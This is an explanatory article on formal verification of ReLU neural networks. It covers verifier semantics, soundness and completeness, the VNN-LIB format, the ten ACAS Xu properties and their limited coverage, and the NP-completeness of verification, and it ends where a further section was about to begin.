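# Formal verification of neural networks against input-output properties

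## What does it mean to prove that one set of inputs always leads to another set of outputs?

Formal verification of neural networks aims to prove that a trained network gives acceptable outputs for every input in some region, not just for the inputs someone has tried. Computer scientists have verified ordinary programs and computer chips for decades, but networks pose a different problem because no engineer writes the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Training derives that rule from a finite set of examples, and the network then receives inputs that were not among them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) took up the problem for ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn away from an intruding aircraft. Researchers still test their tools on those networks.

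A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a region of permitted outputs. It tries either to prove that every input in the input region leads to a permitted output, or to find an input there that does not.

### The network as a function

For the verifier's purposes a network is a function in the school sense, since the same numbers going in always give the same numbers coming out. A feed-forward network arranges its nodes in layers, and each node holds one number. To get the value of a node in a hidden layer (any layer between the inputs and the outputs), one multiplies each value in the preceding layer by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and adds a fixed constant, the bias. One then applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), short for rectified linear unit. A positive sum passes through unchanged, and the ReLU is active; a negative sum becomes 0, and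 the ReLU is inactive. If the column V₁ holds the input values, W₂ the table of weights and B₂ the biases, then the first hidden layer is

V₂ = ReLU(W₂V₁ + B₂),

and the same rule, with new weights and biases, gives each later hidden layer. The output layer usually leaves out the ReLU, so that scores can be negative. Training chooses the weights and biases, and the verifier treats them as constants.

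Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input, two hidden nodes, one output and no biases. Suppose the first hidden node computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output is the first minus the second. For x = 3, the hidden values are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −2, they are 0 and 2, and the output is −2. The output always equals the input, though this is not obvious from the weights until one works through the two cases.

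If we change one weight so that the output adds the two hidden values instead of subtracting them, the output is 2 for x = −2, and |x| in general. The graph now has a corner at zero, where one ReLU switches off and the other switches on. Larger networks have many more corners, but their graphs still consist of straight or flat pieces joined where some ReLU switches on or off.

### The property and its negation

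Call the network f, the input region B and the output region C. The property to prove is

for all x in B, f(x) lies in C.

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and slows it for traffic. The network takes the car's own speed, the relative speed of the vehicle in front, and the distance between the two, and outputs a suggested acceleration. The input region is a box, meaning that each input has its own interval: 0 to 50 for the car's speed, −50 to 50 for the relative speed, and 0 to 150 for the distance. The output region is the interval from −3 to 1, the limits of the production system that the network should imitate. The property is that for every input in the box, the network suggests an acceleration within those limits.

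*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which a verifier searches for a counterexample to this statement, an x in B for which f(x) lies outside C, and either finds one or concludes that there is none. This settles the original question, because the statement is true exactly when no counterexample exists. The search is also a kind of problem that computer scientists already know how to approach, which is to decide whether any assignment of numbers satisfies a list of equations and inequalities all at once. The layers of the network go into the list as equations, the box as inequalities on the inputs, and the forbidden outputs as inequalities on the outputs.

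The vocabulary comes from the same tradition. The answer is SAT, for satisfiable, if some assignment satisfies the whole list, and UNSAT if none does. These terms can confuse newcomers because SAT is the bad result. It means that the verifier has found a counterexample, while UNSAT means that the property holds.

Negating a property that requires several conditions at once produces a list of alternatives, any of which is enough for a counterexample. The cruise-control output must be at least −3 *and* at most 1, so a counterexample is an input whose output is below −3 *or* above 1. Local robustness requires all inputs within a set distance of a given input to receive the same label, so for an image classifier with ten labels, a counterexample is a nearby image that receives any of the nine other labels. The verifier can check each alternative as a separate query, and the property holds only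 if every query returns UNSAT.

Besides SAT and UNSAT, a run in the field's annual contest can end in a timeout, a runtime error or the answer "unknown", none of which earns points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). None of these outcomes is evidence about the network. If the verifier times out, the property may be true, or it may fail at a point the search had not yet reached.

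### Why a million passed tests are not a proof

A small network with one input shows what is at stake. Let x range from 0 to 1, and let

f(x) = 1000 × [ReLU(x − 0.503) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.504) + ReLU(x − 0.505)].

Up to x = 0.503, all three ReLUs are inactive and f is 0. Then f rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.504, falls back to 0 at x = 0.505, and stays there because the three terms cancel. If the requirement is f(x) ≤ 0.5, it fails only for inputs between 0.5035 and 0.5045.

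A tester who tries 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 gets an output of 0 all 101 times. Halving the step still misses the violation, because the new grid has no points between 0.500 and 0.505. A thousand random inputs would all miss it more than a third of the time. Most programs search for counterexamples by following the function's slope uphill, but a search that starts at 0.2 has no slope to follow because the graph is flat there.

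Random testing is much less likely to find a violation when a network has more inputs. If a network has five inputs, and a violation spans one hundredth of the range of each, the violation fills one part in ten billion of the box. Testing 1.5 million random inputs would have about a 1 in 6,700 chance of hitting it. Katz and colleagues report that earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system used the same number of simulated encounters, and they object that such testing cannot show that a continuous network has no faults.

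A proof can cover infinitely many inputs because it uses the network's known weights to reason about whole intervals. The function above can bend only at 0.503, 0.504 and 0.505, so it consists of four straight pieces, each of which takes its largest value at one of its ends. Five evaluations, at the three bends and at 0 and 1, are therefore enough to determine whether the requirement holds for every x between 0 and 1. Here they find the counterexample x = 0.504. Replacing the factor 1000 with 400 lowers the peak to 0.4, and the same five evaluations then prove that the requirement holds. A tester who treats the network as a black box cannot prove this, however long the testing goes on.

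A computer can represent only finitely many numbers. The common 32-bit format has about a billion values between 0 and 1, so one could test a one-input network on all of them. With five such inputs, there are around 10⁴⁵ combinations, which is too many to test in practice.

Trained networks can contain narrow spikes, though perhaps most do not. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a collection of 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct, stable answers at most others. The training planted 206 counterexamples and was designed to keep the usual attacks from finding them easily. Because the counterexamples were planted deliberately, the collection doesn't show how often such points arise by accident. It does show that a violation can exist even when a clever search fails to find one.

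### Sound and complete

A verifier is *sound* if it reports "holds" only when the property does hold. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always settles the query. A verifier can be one without being the other, as the network that computes |x| illustrates.

For inputs from −1 to 1, the network's output |x| never exceeds 1, so it meets the requirement that the output be at most 1.5. Suppose a method keeps only a range of possible values for each node. It finds that the hidden nodes, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), each lie between 0 and 1, so the output, which is their sum, lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method cannot prove the requirement and must return "unknown". An output of 2 would need both hidden nodes to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. The method does not rule this out because the ranges do not record that the two nodes depend on the same input.

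This method is sound because its range contains every output the network can produce. If the range lies inside the permitted region, so do the outputs. But the method is not complete, and running it longer will not change its result. One remedy is to split the input interval at zero. On each half, one hidden node is always 0, so the computed maximum is 1, which proves the property.

Incomplete methods can still settle many queries. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds on the outputs and returns UNSAT when those bounds rule out a counterexample, or "unknown" otherwise. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, according to Ladner and colleagues.

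SobolBox, another entrant, errs in the opposite direction. It samples the input region, refines the most promising samples, and uses the range of outputs it finds as its estimate of what the network can produce. If that estimate rules out a violation, SobolBox reports UNSAT. The estimate is never too wide, but it can be too narrow, since the samples could miss a spike like the one above. SobolBox's author describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

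Completeness is of little use without soundness. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of PyRAT, a French verifier, say that their tool is complete for ReLU networks because it will always return true or false given enough time. By that wording alone, a program that printed "holds" for every query would also be complete. The completeness claim is meaningful because they also claim that PyRAT is sound, meaning that its computed bounds always contain the true outputs.

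The definition of soundness covers only the answer "holds" (UNSAT) because errors in that answer are harder to detect. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but an UNSAT answer comes with no input to test.

### How a query reaches a tool

In current practice, a query consists of two files. The first contains the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format for moving trained models between software frameworks. ONNX stores the network's weights and a graph of its operations, such as matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU. The second file contains the property in VNN-LIB, a small language that borrows its bracketed notation from SMT-LIB, the standard input language of general-purpose logic solvers. Because the property is in a separate file, the verifier can work on the same model file that the engineers will deploy.

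For the spike network, the heart of the VNN-LIB file would be three lines, with X_0 for the input and Y_0 for the output:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.5))
```

The first two lines describe the input region. The third describes the *forbidden* outputs, because the file as a whole is the description of a counterexample, and the verifier has to determine whether any input makes all three lines true. (The exact negation of "at most 0.5" would be a strict inequality. With >= the value 0.5 itself counts as a violation, so UNSAT proves very slightly more than the requirement demanded.)

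The writer of the file has to carry out the negation by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues complain, and it is easy to get wrong. Published descriptions of the format have also differed. Demarchi and colleagues, presenting the first version of the standard, describe the output constraints as the safe zone, whereas under the competition's rules they define a violation. If someone writes the cruise-control limits, −3 to 1, into a file as the safe zone and runs a verifier that follows the competition's rules, it will report the first input it finds with an acceleration inside those limits as a "counterexample". The files can also be inconveniently long. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property for an image classifier that takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

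Daggitt (2025) announced VNN-LIB 2.0 that December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. The new version lets a single query refer to several networks, several inputs and outputs of each, and the values of hidden nodes. It also adds explicit number types, a formal grammar and a formal semantics, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. Under this semantics, a query is satisfiable exactly when some input makes all its assertions true.

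## What did the ten ACAS Xu properties require?

ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu) is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The 45 networks handle its horizontal manoeuvres, choosing one of five advisories based on the positions and velocities of two aircraft. Clear of conflict (COC) means that the aircraft need not turn. Weak left and weak right mean a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right mean a turn of 3 degrees per second.

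### From one table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities. They had a computer calculate a score for every action in every situation, instead of writing rules for when to turn. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the resulting raw table at hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing the number of situations by a factor of 180 left 120 million, with five scores each, which still took over 2 GB. They thought that older certified aircraft computers could handle about 120 MB.

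They therefore trained a neural network to approximate the table. A single network with 600,000 weights and biases took up only 2.4 MB, but computing an advisory took 50 times as long as looking it up, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within one second. So they divided the table by two of its seven inputs. One is the previous advisory, which has five possible values. The other is τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, for which they used nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. They trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations, and only one network runs in each situation.

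The remaining five inputs go into the network:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, from 0 to 60,760 feet;
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, measured from the aircraft's own heading, from −π to π radians (positive angles are to the left);
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, also from −π to π (0 means the same direction, and both −π and π mean the opposite one);
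- v_own, the aircraft's own speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second;
- v_int, the intruder's speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second.

The inputs feed into six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, followed by five outputs, one score per advisory. The system selects the advisory with the *lowest* score. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases: 300 leading into the first hidden layer, 2,550 into each of the other five, and 255 into the outputs. All 45 networks together have about 600,000, which take up less than 3 MB.

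### Did these networks ever fly?

Papers on verification sometimes describe the networks as flight software. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ReluVal, says that ACAS Xu uses neural networks, that NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration tested it successfully, and that over 30,000 passenger and cargo aircraft are due to receive it. This seems to conflate several things. Passenger and cargo aircraft are the market for a sister system, ACAS Xa, which gives climb and descend advisories.

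NASA flew ACAS Xu at Edwards Air Force Base in November and December 2014 (Marston and Baca, 2015, *ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests*). The proposal to replace the table with a network came in 2016, from Julian, Lopez and colleagues in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They mention the 2014 flights as past events and warn of "significant certification concerns" about networks. NASA (2018) lists a second ACAS Xu flight test in the summer of 2017, but gives only its name and date, so we can't tell from it whether a network was on board.

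The adopted standard points more clearly to lookup tables. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, published it in December 2020 as *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)*. Its algorithm volume refers readers elsewhere for the optimisation of "the lookup tables". *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) also states that the system in operation relies on certified tables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) still treats neural compression as research into how the ACAS X family might fit on existing aircraft computers, the latest of which have 512 MB of memory.

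At least one source, the International Federation of Airworthiness, contradicts this by describing onboard versions of ACAS X as compressed with deep neural networks, but the standard is better evidence. Someone may have flown the 45 networks experimentally, but Bak and Tran (2022) rightly call them an early prototype in the title *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, so any proof about them applies to a research prototype.

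### The ten statements

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, aiming to show that the networks give no unnecessary turning advisories, give a consistent advisory across each region of similar situations, and advise no strong turns when τ is large. In the table below, distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Inputs not listed in a row may take any value in their ranges. The last column identifies single networks by previous advisory and τ.

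| No. | Plain statement | Input region | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the COC score is at most 1500 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | all 45 |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC does not have the highest (worst) score | same as property 1 | the 36 with a previous advisory other than COC |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not COC | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | 42: all but COC with τ = 60, 80 or 100 |
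| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower: not COC | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | same 42 as property 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near, coming from the left: strong right | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; v_int ≤ 400 | COC, τ = 0 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: COC | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; θ ≥ 0.7 or θ ≤ −0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005 | COC, τ = 0 |
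| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | every input in the domain | COC, τ = 100 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": COC or weak left | −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; v_own ≥ 600; v_int ≥ 600 | weak left, τ = 100 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left all the same | 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; v_own ≤ 150; v_int ≤ 150 | weak right, τ = 5 |
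| 10 | Intruder far away: COC | 36,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; θ ≥ 0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; v_own ≥ 900; v_int ≥ 600 | strong left, τ = 20 |

Each property's input region is a single box, except in property 6, where it is two boxes because θ may lie on either side of the aircraft but not near the nose. The regions vary greatly in size. Property 7 covers its network's entire input domain, and Reluplex timed out on it. Property 4 fixes ψ at exactly 0, so it excludes an intruder whose heading differs by even a thousandth of a degree. Its box contains infinitely many inputs but has no volume.

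None of the ten properties requires the networks to agree with the table they were meant to replace, so a network could satisfy all ten and still differ from the table in situations that no property covers. Boniol and colleagues checked five of the networks against ACAS Xu tables, entry by entry. The networks matched 92 to 99% of the entries where the advisory was COC, but only 57 to 70% of those where it was a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from a change of table. The table that Julian and colleagues compressed in 2018 had 120 million situations in all, whereas the tables Boniol and colleagues used have nearly 90 million for each of the five previous advisories.

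### What the properties say about distant intruders

Properties 6 and 10 require that a distant intruder not cause a needless turn, but only in very few situations. Property 1 does not require this, although it may seem to on a quick reading.

Property 1 limits the COC score to 1,500 but does not constrain the other four scores, and the network advises whichever option scores lowest. If COC scored 1,400 and weak left had the lowest score, 10, the property would hold and the network would advise a left turn.

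Katz and colleagues proved property 1 on 41 of the 45 networks. On 35 networks, they found counterexamples to property 2, which are inputs in the same box for which COC scored worst of all. At least 31 networks therefore satisfy property 1 while ranking COC last somewhere in the box. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and property 2 covers only cases where that advisory was a turn.

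The limit of 1500 also looks very generous. *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a guide from MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, converts scores to the rescaled units used in the verification competition by subtracting 7.52 and dividing by 373.95. This turns 1500 into 3.99. Julian and colleagues say that they normalised the scores to a mean of zero and a range of one. If 373.95 is that range, a network would violate property 1 only when its score exceeded the average by about four times the full range of scores in its training data, so the property would rule out little besides extreme errors.

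The same conversion explains the odd-looking distance in property 1. On the rescaled inputs, 55,947.691 feet is exactly 0.6, and the two speed limits are 0.45 and −0.45. These round numbers describe a strange encounter, in which an unmanned aircraft flies at 780 miles per hour or more, faster than sound at sea level, and the intruder, over ten miles away, flies at 41 miles per hour at most.

Properties 6 and 10 require COC to have the lowest score, but each covers a single network and only intruders flying almost exactly opposite to the aircraft's own heading. The intruder's heading may vary by 0.005 radians (0.29 degrees) in property 6 and by 0.01 radians (0.57 degrees) in property 10, in one direction only. Headings are encoded from −π to π, so one that deviates by a tenth of a degree the other way has a value near +π and falls outside both properties' ranges. These narrow ranges may have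 come from the pictures engineers use to inspect these systems, which show the advisory for every position of the intruder with its heading and both aircraft's speeds fixed.

The share of the domain that each property covers is the product of five fractions, one for each input. Each fraction is the width of the property's interval divided by the full width of that input. The calculation excludes distances above 60,760 feet in property 6 because they lie outside the domain.

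| Input (full width) | Property 1 | Property 6 | Property 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (60,760) | 4,812 / 60,760 = 0.0792 | 48,760 / 60,760 = 0.8025 | 24,760 / 60,760 = 0.4075 |
| θ (6.283) | 1 | 4.883 / 6.283 = 0.7772 | 2.442 / 6.283 = 0.3886 |
| ψ (6.283) | 1 | 0.005 / 6.283 = 0.000796 | 0.01 / 6.283 = 0.00159 |
| v_own (1,100) | 55 / 1,100 = 0.05 | 1 | 300 / 1,100 = 0.2727 |
| v_int (1,200) | 60 / 1,200 = 0.05 | 1 | 600 / 1,200 = 0.5 |
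| **Share of domain** | **0.02%** | **0.05%** | **0.003%** |

These are shares of the domain's volume, not of flights, and real encounters are not spread evenly over the domain. For example, the headings in property 6 may be more common than its share suggests, because aircraft can fly in opposite directions along the same route. Each share also covers only one network. Property 1 applies to all 45 networks, but if each network counts equally, property 6 covers about 0.001% of the whole system and property 10 less than a tenth of that.

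The English descriptions are far broader than the properties themselves. Katz and colleagues summarise property 6 as saying that the network advises COC if the intruder is sufficiently far away. If "sufficiently far" means 12,000 feet or more, this description covers 80% of the network's domain, about 1,600 times as much as the property does. For property 10, the corresponding figures are 41% and about 12,000 times. Nearly all of the difference for property 6 comes from the intruder's heading, ψ, which the description does not mention. If ψ could take any value, the property would cover 62% of the domain.

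Allowing any heading would also make this a bad requirement. As written, the property covers only intruders that are at least 40 degrees off the nose and flying the opposite way, so if neither aircraft turns, they pass at least roughly 7,700 feet apart. With any heading allowed, the intruder could be 12,000 feet away, 40 degrees off the nose and on a converging course, with both aircraft flying at 1,200 feet per second. They would meet in less than seven seconds. The property applies to the network for τ = 0, when the aircraft have no vertical separation left, so COC would be the wrong advice.

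## Why is the problem hard?

The ReLUs are the only nonlinear operations in a ReLU network. If we knew which of them were active at a counterexample, finding it would be easy. An active ReLU with incoming sum s and output h satisfies s ≥ 0 and h = s, and an inactive one satisfies s ≤ 0 and h = 0. Every equation and inequality in the query would then be linear, making the query a linear program. Computers routinely solve linear programs with thousands of unknowns.

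Nobody knows the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs in advance, however, so the obvious method is to try every pattern. The network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has four:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Condition on x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0 | x |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 | −x |
| active | active | x = 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 |

For inputs from −1 to 1, none of these four linear programs allows an output above 1.5, which proves the property that the simple range calculation earlier could not. A third ReLU would double the number of patterns to eight, and n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ. Katz and colleagues note that a solver which treats each ReLU as an either-or choice may have to check every pattern. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. At a billion linear programs a second, checking them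 all would take more than 10⁷³ years.

### What "NP-complete" means

A cleverer method might avoid most of these cases, but there is good reason to doubt that any method always can. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the certificate takes to find. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, including many scheduling and routing problems that people have studied for decades. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists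 believe none exists (in symbols, P ≠ NP).

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Deciding whether the property *holds* reverses the yes and no answers, so it is co-NP-complete, as Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. This difference matters in practice because no known kind of certificate for UNSAT, the result that no counterexample exists, is always short.

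### Turning a formula into a network

To show that verification is at least as hard as the other problems in NP, it is enough to translate one NP-complete problem into it. Katz and colleagues used 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c).

Each bracket is a clause of three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is true if every clause contains at least one true literal.

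The corresponding network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Katz and colleagues assemble it from three small parts, which they call gadgets. The negation gadget computes 1 − x, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The clause gadget takes the three literals and computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three literals are 0, then y = 1 − 1 = 0. If one or more of them is 1, the maximum is 0 and y = 1. The ReLU is there so that a clause with two or three true literals still counts only once. Finally, the conjunction gadget adds up the values of the clauses. Here are two of the eight possible assignments:

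| (a, b, c) | a or b or c | not a or b or not c | not a or not b or c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 + 0 + 0 gives 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 gives 1 | 0 + 1 + 0 gives 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 + 0 + 1 gives 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 gives 0 | 0 + 1 + 1 gives 1 | 2 |

The total is 3 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, a fast verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly by checking whether the output can equal 3.

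### The step that fails, and its repair

A query cannot impose that restriction directly. Linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow every number in between. Katz and colleagues therefore let each input range over the interval from 0 to 1 and add another gadget, which computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for some very small ε. They require its value to lie between 0 and ε, and state that this holds only if x is within ε of 0 or 1.

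The requirement holds for every x in the interval. With ε = 0.1, the gadget's output is 0.1 at x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 0.1, stays there until x = 0.9, and rises back to 0.1 at x = 1. The output never exceeds ε, so even x = 0.5, where the output is 0, meets the requirement.

The translation turns every formula into a query with the answer SAT, even "(a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a)", which no assignment satisfies. If every input is 0.5, each negated input is also 0.5, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause gadget gives 1. The total then equals the number of clauses, as the query requires. Because the answer is the same for every formula, the translation cannot show that verification is hard.

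The repair is small. If we require the gadget's value to *equal* ε, with ε below ½, only x = 0 and x = 1 pass, and the rest of the construction works as intended. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, published essentially this repair. Their gadget computes

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is the distance of x from ½, minus ½, and they require it to be 0. They add that Katz and colleagues had meanwhile fixed this step in a different way in an extended version of their paper.

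Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the 2017 proof, which has to show that the problem belongs to NP. The theorem is correct, but the proof is incomplete. Katz and colleagues used a counterexample as the certificate, which can be checked by running the network. They gave no reason why some counterexample must have a reasonably short description, and without one, writing the certificate down might take exponential time. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active, which takes one bit per ReLU and can be checked by solving a single linear program. In a longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), they show that the original certificate also works, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of moderate length.

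### How simple can a hard network be?

One might hope that hardness needs deep networks. Sälzer and Lange rule this out with a network that has one hidden layer and one output:

y = Σ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's literals).

The left-hand sum runs over the inputs and the right-hand sum over the clauses. Each input between 0 and 1 adds its distance from ½, which is at most ½, and each clause subtracts 1 if all its literals are false. With three variables, y can reach 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause has a true literal. In the example above, (1, 0, 0) gives 1.5, (1, 0, 1) gives 0.5, and the point with every input at ½ gives 0. The problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when all weights and biases come from three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

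Verification remains hard when numbers are rounded, as they are on real computers. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that verification with linear input and output regions is still NP-complete when the network computes in arithmetic of a fixed finite precision. They attribute the greater difficulty suggested by an earlier result to the richer language it used for writing properties, rather than to rounding.

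Some related questions appear to be harder. One is whether a network contains a backdoor, a trigger pattern that makes it misbehave on every input in some set. When the trigger comes from a finite alphabet, Wurm places this question one level above ordinary verification. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial number of robustness queries would be enough to answer it. Wurm also considers weights that may vary within given ranges, as they might after a memory fault. Verification is then NP-hard even if the network has no ReLUs, because unknown weights multiply unknown values and the equations are no longer linear.

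### When there are only a few inputs

The networks built from formulas need one input per variable, whereas an ACAS Xu network has five inputs. Having few inputs greatly reduces the number of on/off patterns that can occur among the ReLUs. For example, the spike network described earlier has three ReLUs, which would allow eight patterns, but they switch on one after another as x rises from 0 to 1, so only four patterns occur.

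With more inputs, each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches along a flat boundary through the input space. Fifty such boundaries in five dimensions create at most 2,369,936 pieces, compared with 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) conceivable on-off patterns for that layer. Within each piece, the sums entering the next layer are again linear in the inputs, so the next 50 ReLUs can divide it in the same way. Six hidden layers therefore give at most about 2 × 10³⁸ pieces, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns but still too many to list.

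Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse an algorithm that lists the network's linear pieces layer by layer and solves linear programs in each. For a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each, it takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the query. This is polynomial time if the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, but for the ACAS Xu networks the exponent is 5 × 6 = 30. Froese and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This conjecture states that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP.

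If the number of layers can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input, as Froese and colleagues also prove. The digits of one number can encode a whole assignment, and successive layers can read them off. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) do this with very narrow networks in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*. They write the assignment in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so (1, 0, 0) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64. The unused digits leave gaps between the codes, which are necessary because a network's output is continuous and cannot jump. Another part of the network outputs zero only near valid codes, which serves the purpose intended for the faulty gadget of 2017. Verification is therefore NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four ReLUs per layer. With one ReLU per layer it takes polynomial time, and the cases of two and three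 are open.

### What this means for trained networks

NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of the hardest queries grows with size. Unless P = NP, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on all queries. This doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. The 45 ACAS Xu networks and their ten properties form a finite list, which some method might settle quickly. Small queries can be easy even when they are built from 3-SAT formulas. Ladner and colleagues record many answers within a second on a benchmark of such queries from the annual competition.

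The networks in these proofs also have weights chosen to encode a formula, and training seems unlikely to produce them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the problem stays hard when a little random noise is added to the weights and biases, so the hardness doesn't depend on their exact values. The proof starts with formulas for which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two kinds apart is still NP-hard. In the corresponding networks, the gap between a safe and an unsafe output grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight and bias almost never closes it. Soltanalian states that the theorem covers the worst choice of starting network and does not show that typical trained networks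 are hard to verify.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks are much simpler than the worst case. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, argue that a network with random weights has, on average, at most about Nᵈ/d! patterns, where N is its number of ReLUs and d its number of inputs. They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the patterns along two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count began near N²/2, as the formula predicts for two dimensions, and changed little during training. If the same formula held for an ACAS Xu network, it would have about 300⁵/120, or 20 billion, patterns. This estimate extrapolates from slices of other networks, but it suggests far fewer patterns than 2³⁰⁰. Checking 20 billion patterns at a thousand linear programs a second would take about eight months.

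Reluplex needed far fewer cases than that. In proving property 1 on 41 networks, Katz and colleagues counted 1,522,384 splits of a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, or about 37,000 per network. Property 3, whose box is thousands of times smaller, took about 1,240 splits per network. Splitting on roughly 10% of the ReLUs often let them eliminate all the others. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that a verifier does not need to split on a ReLU if the bounds it computes on the sum entering that ReLU show that the sum cannot change sign in the current case.

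## How does a Reluplex-style solver settle a query?

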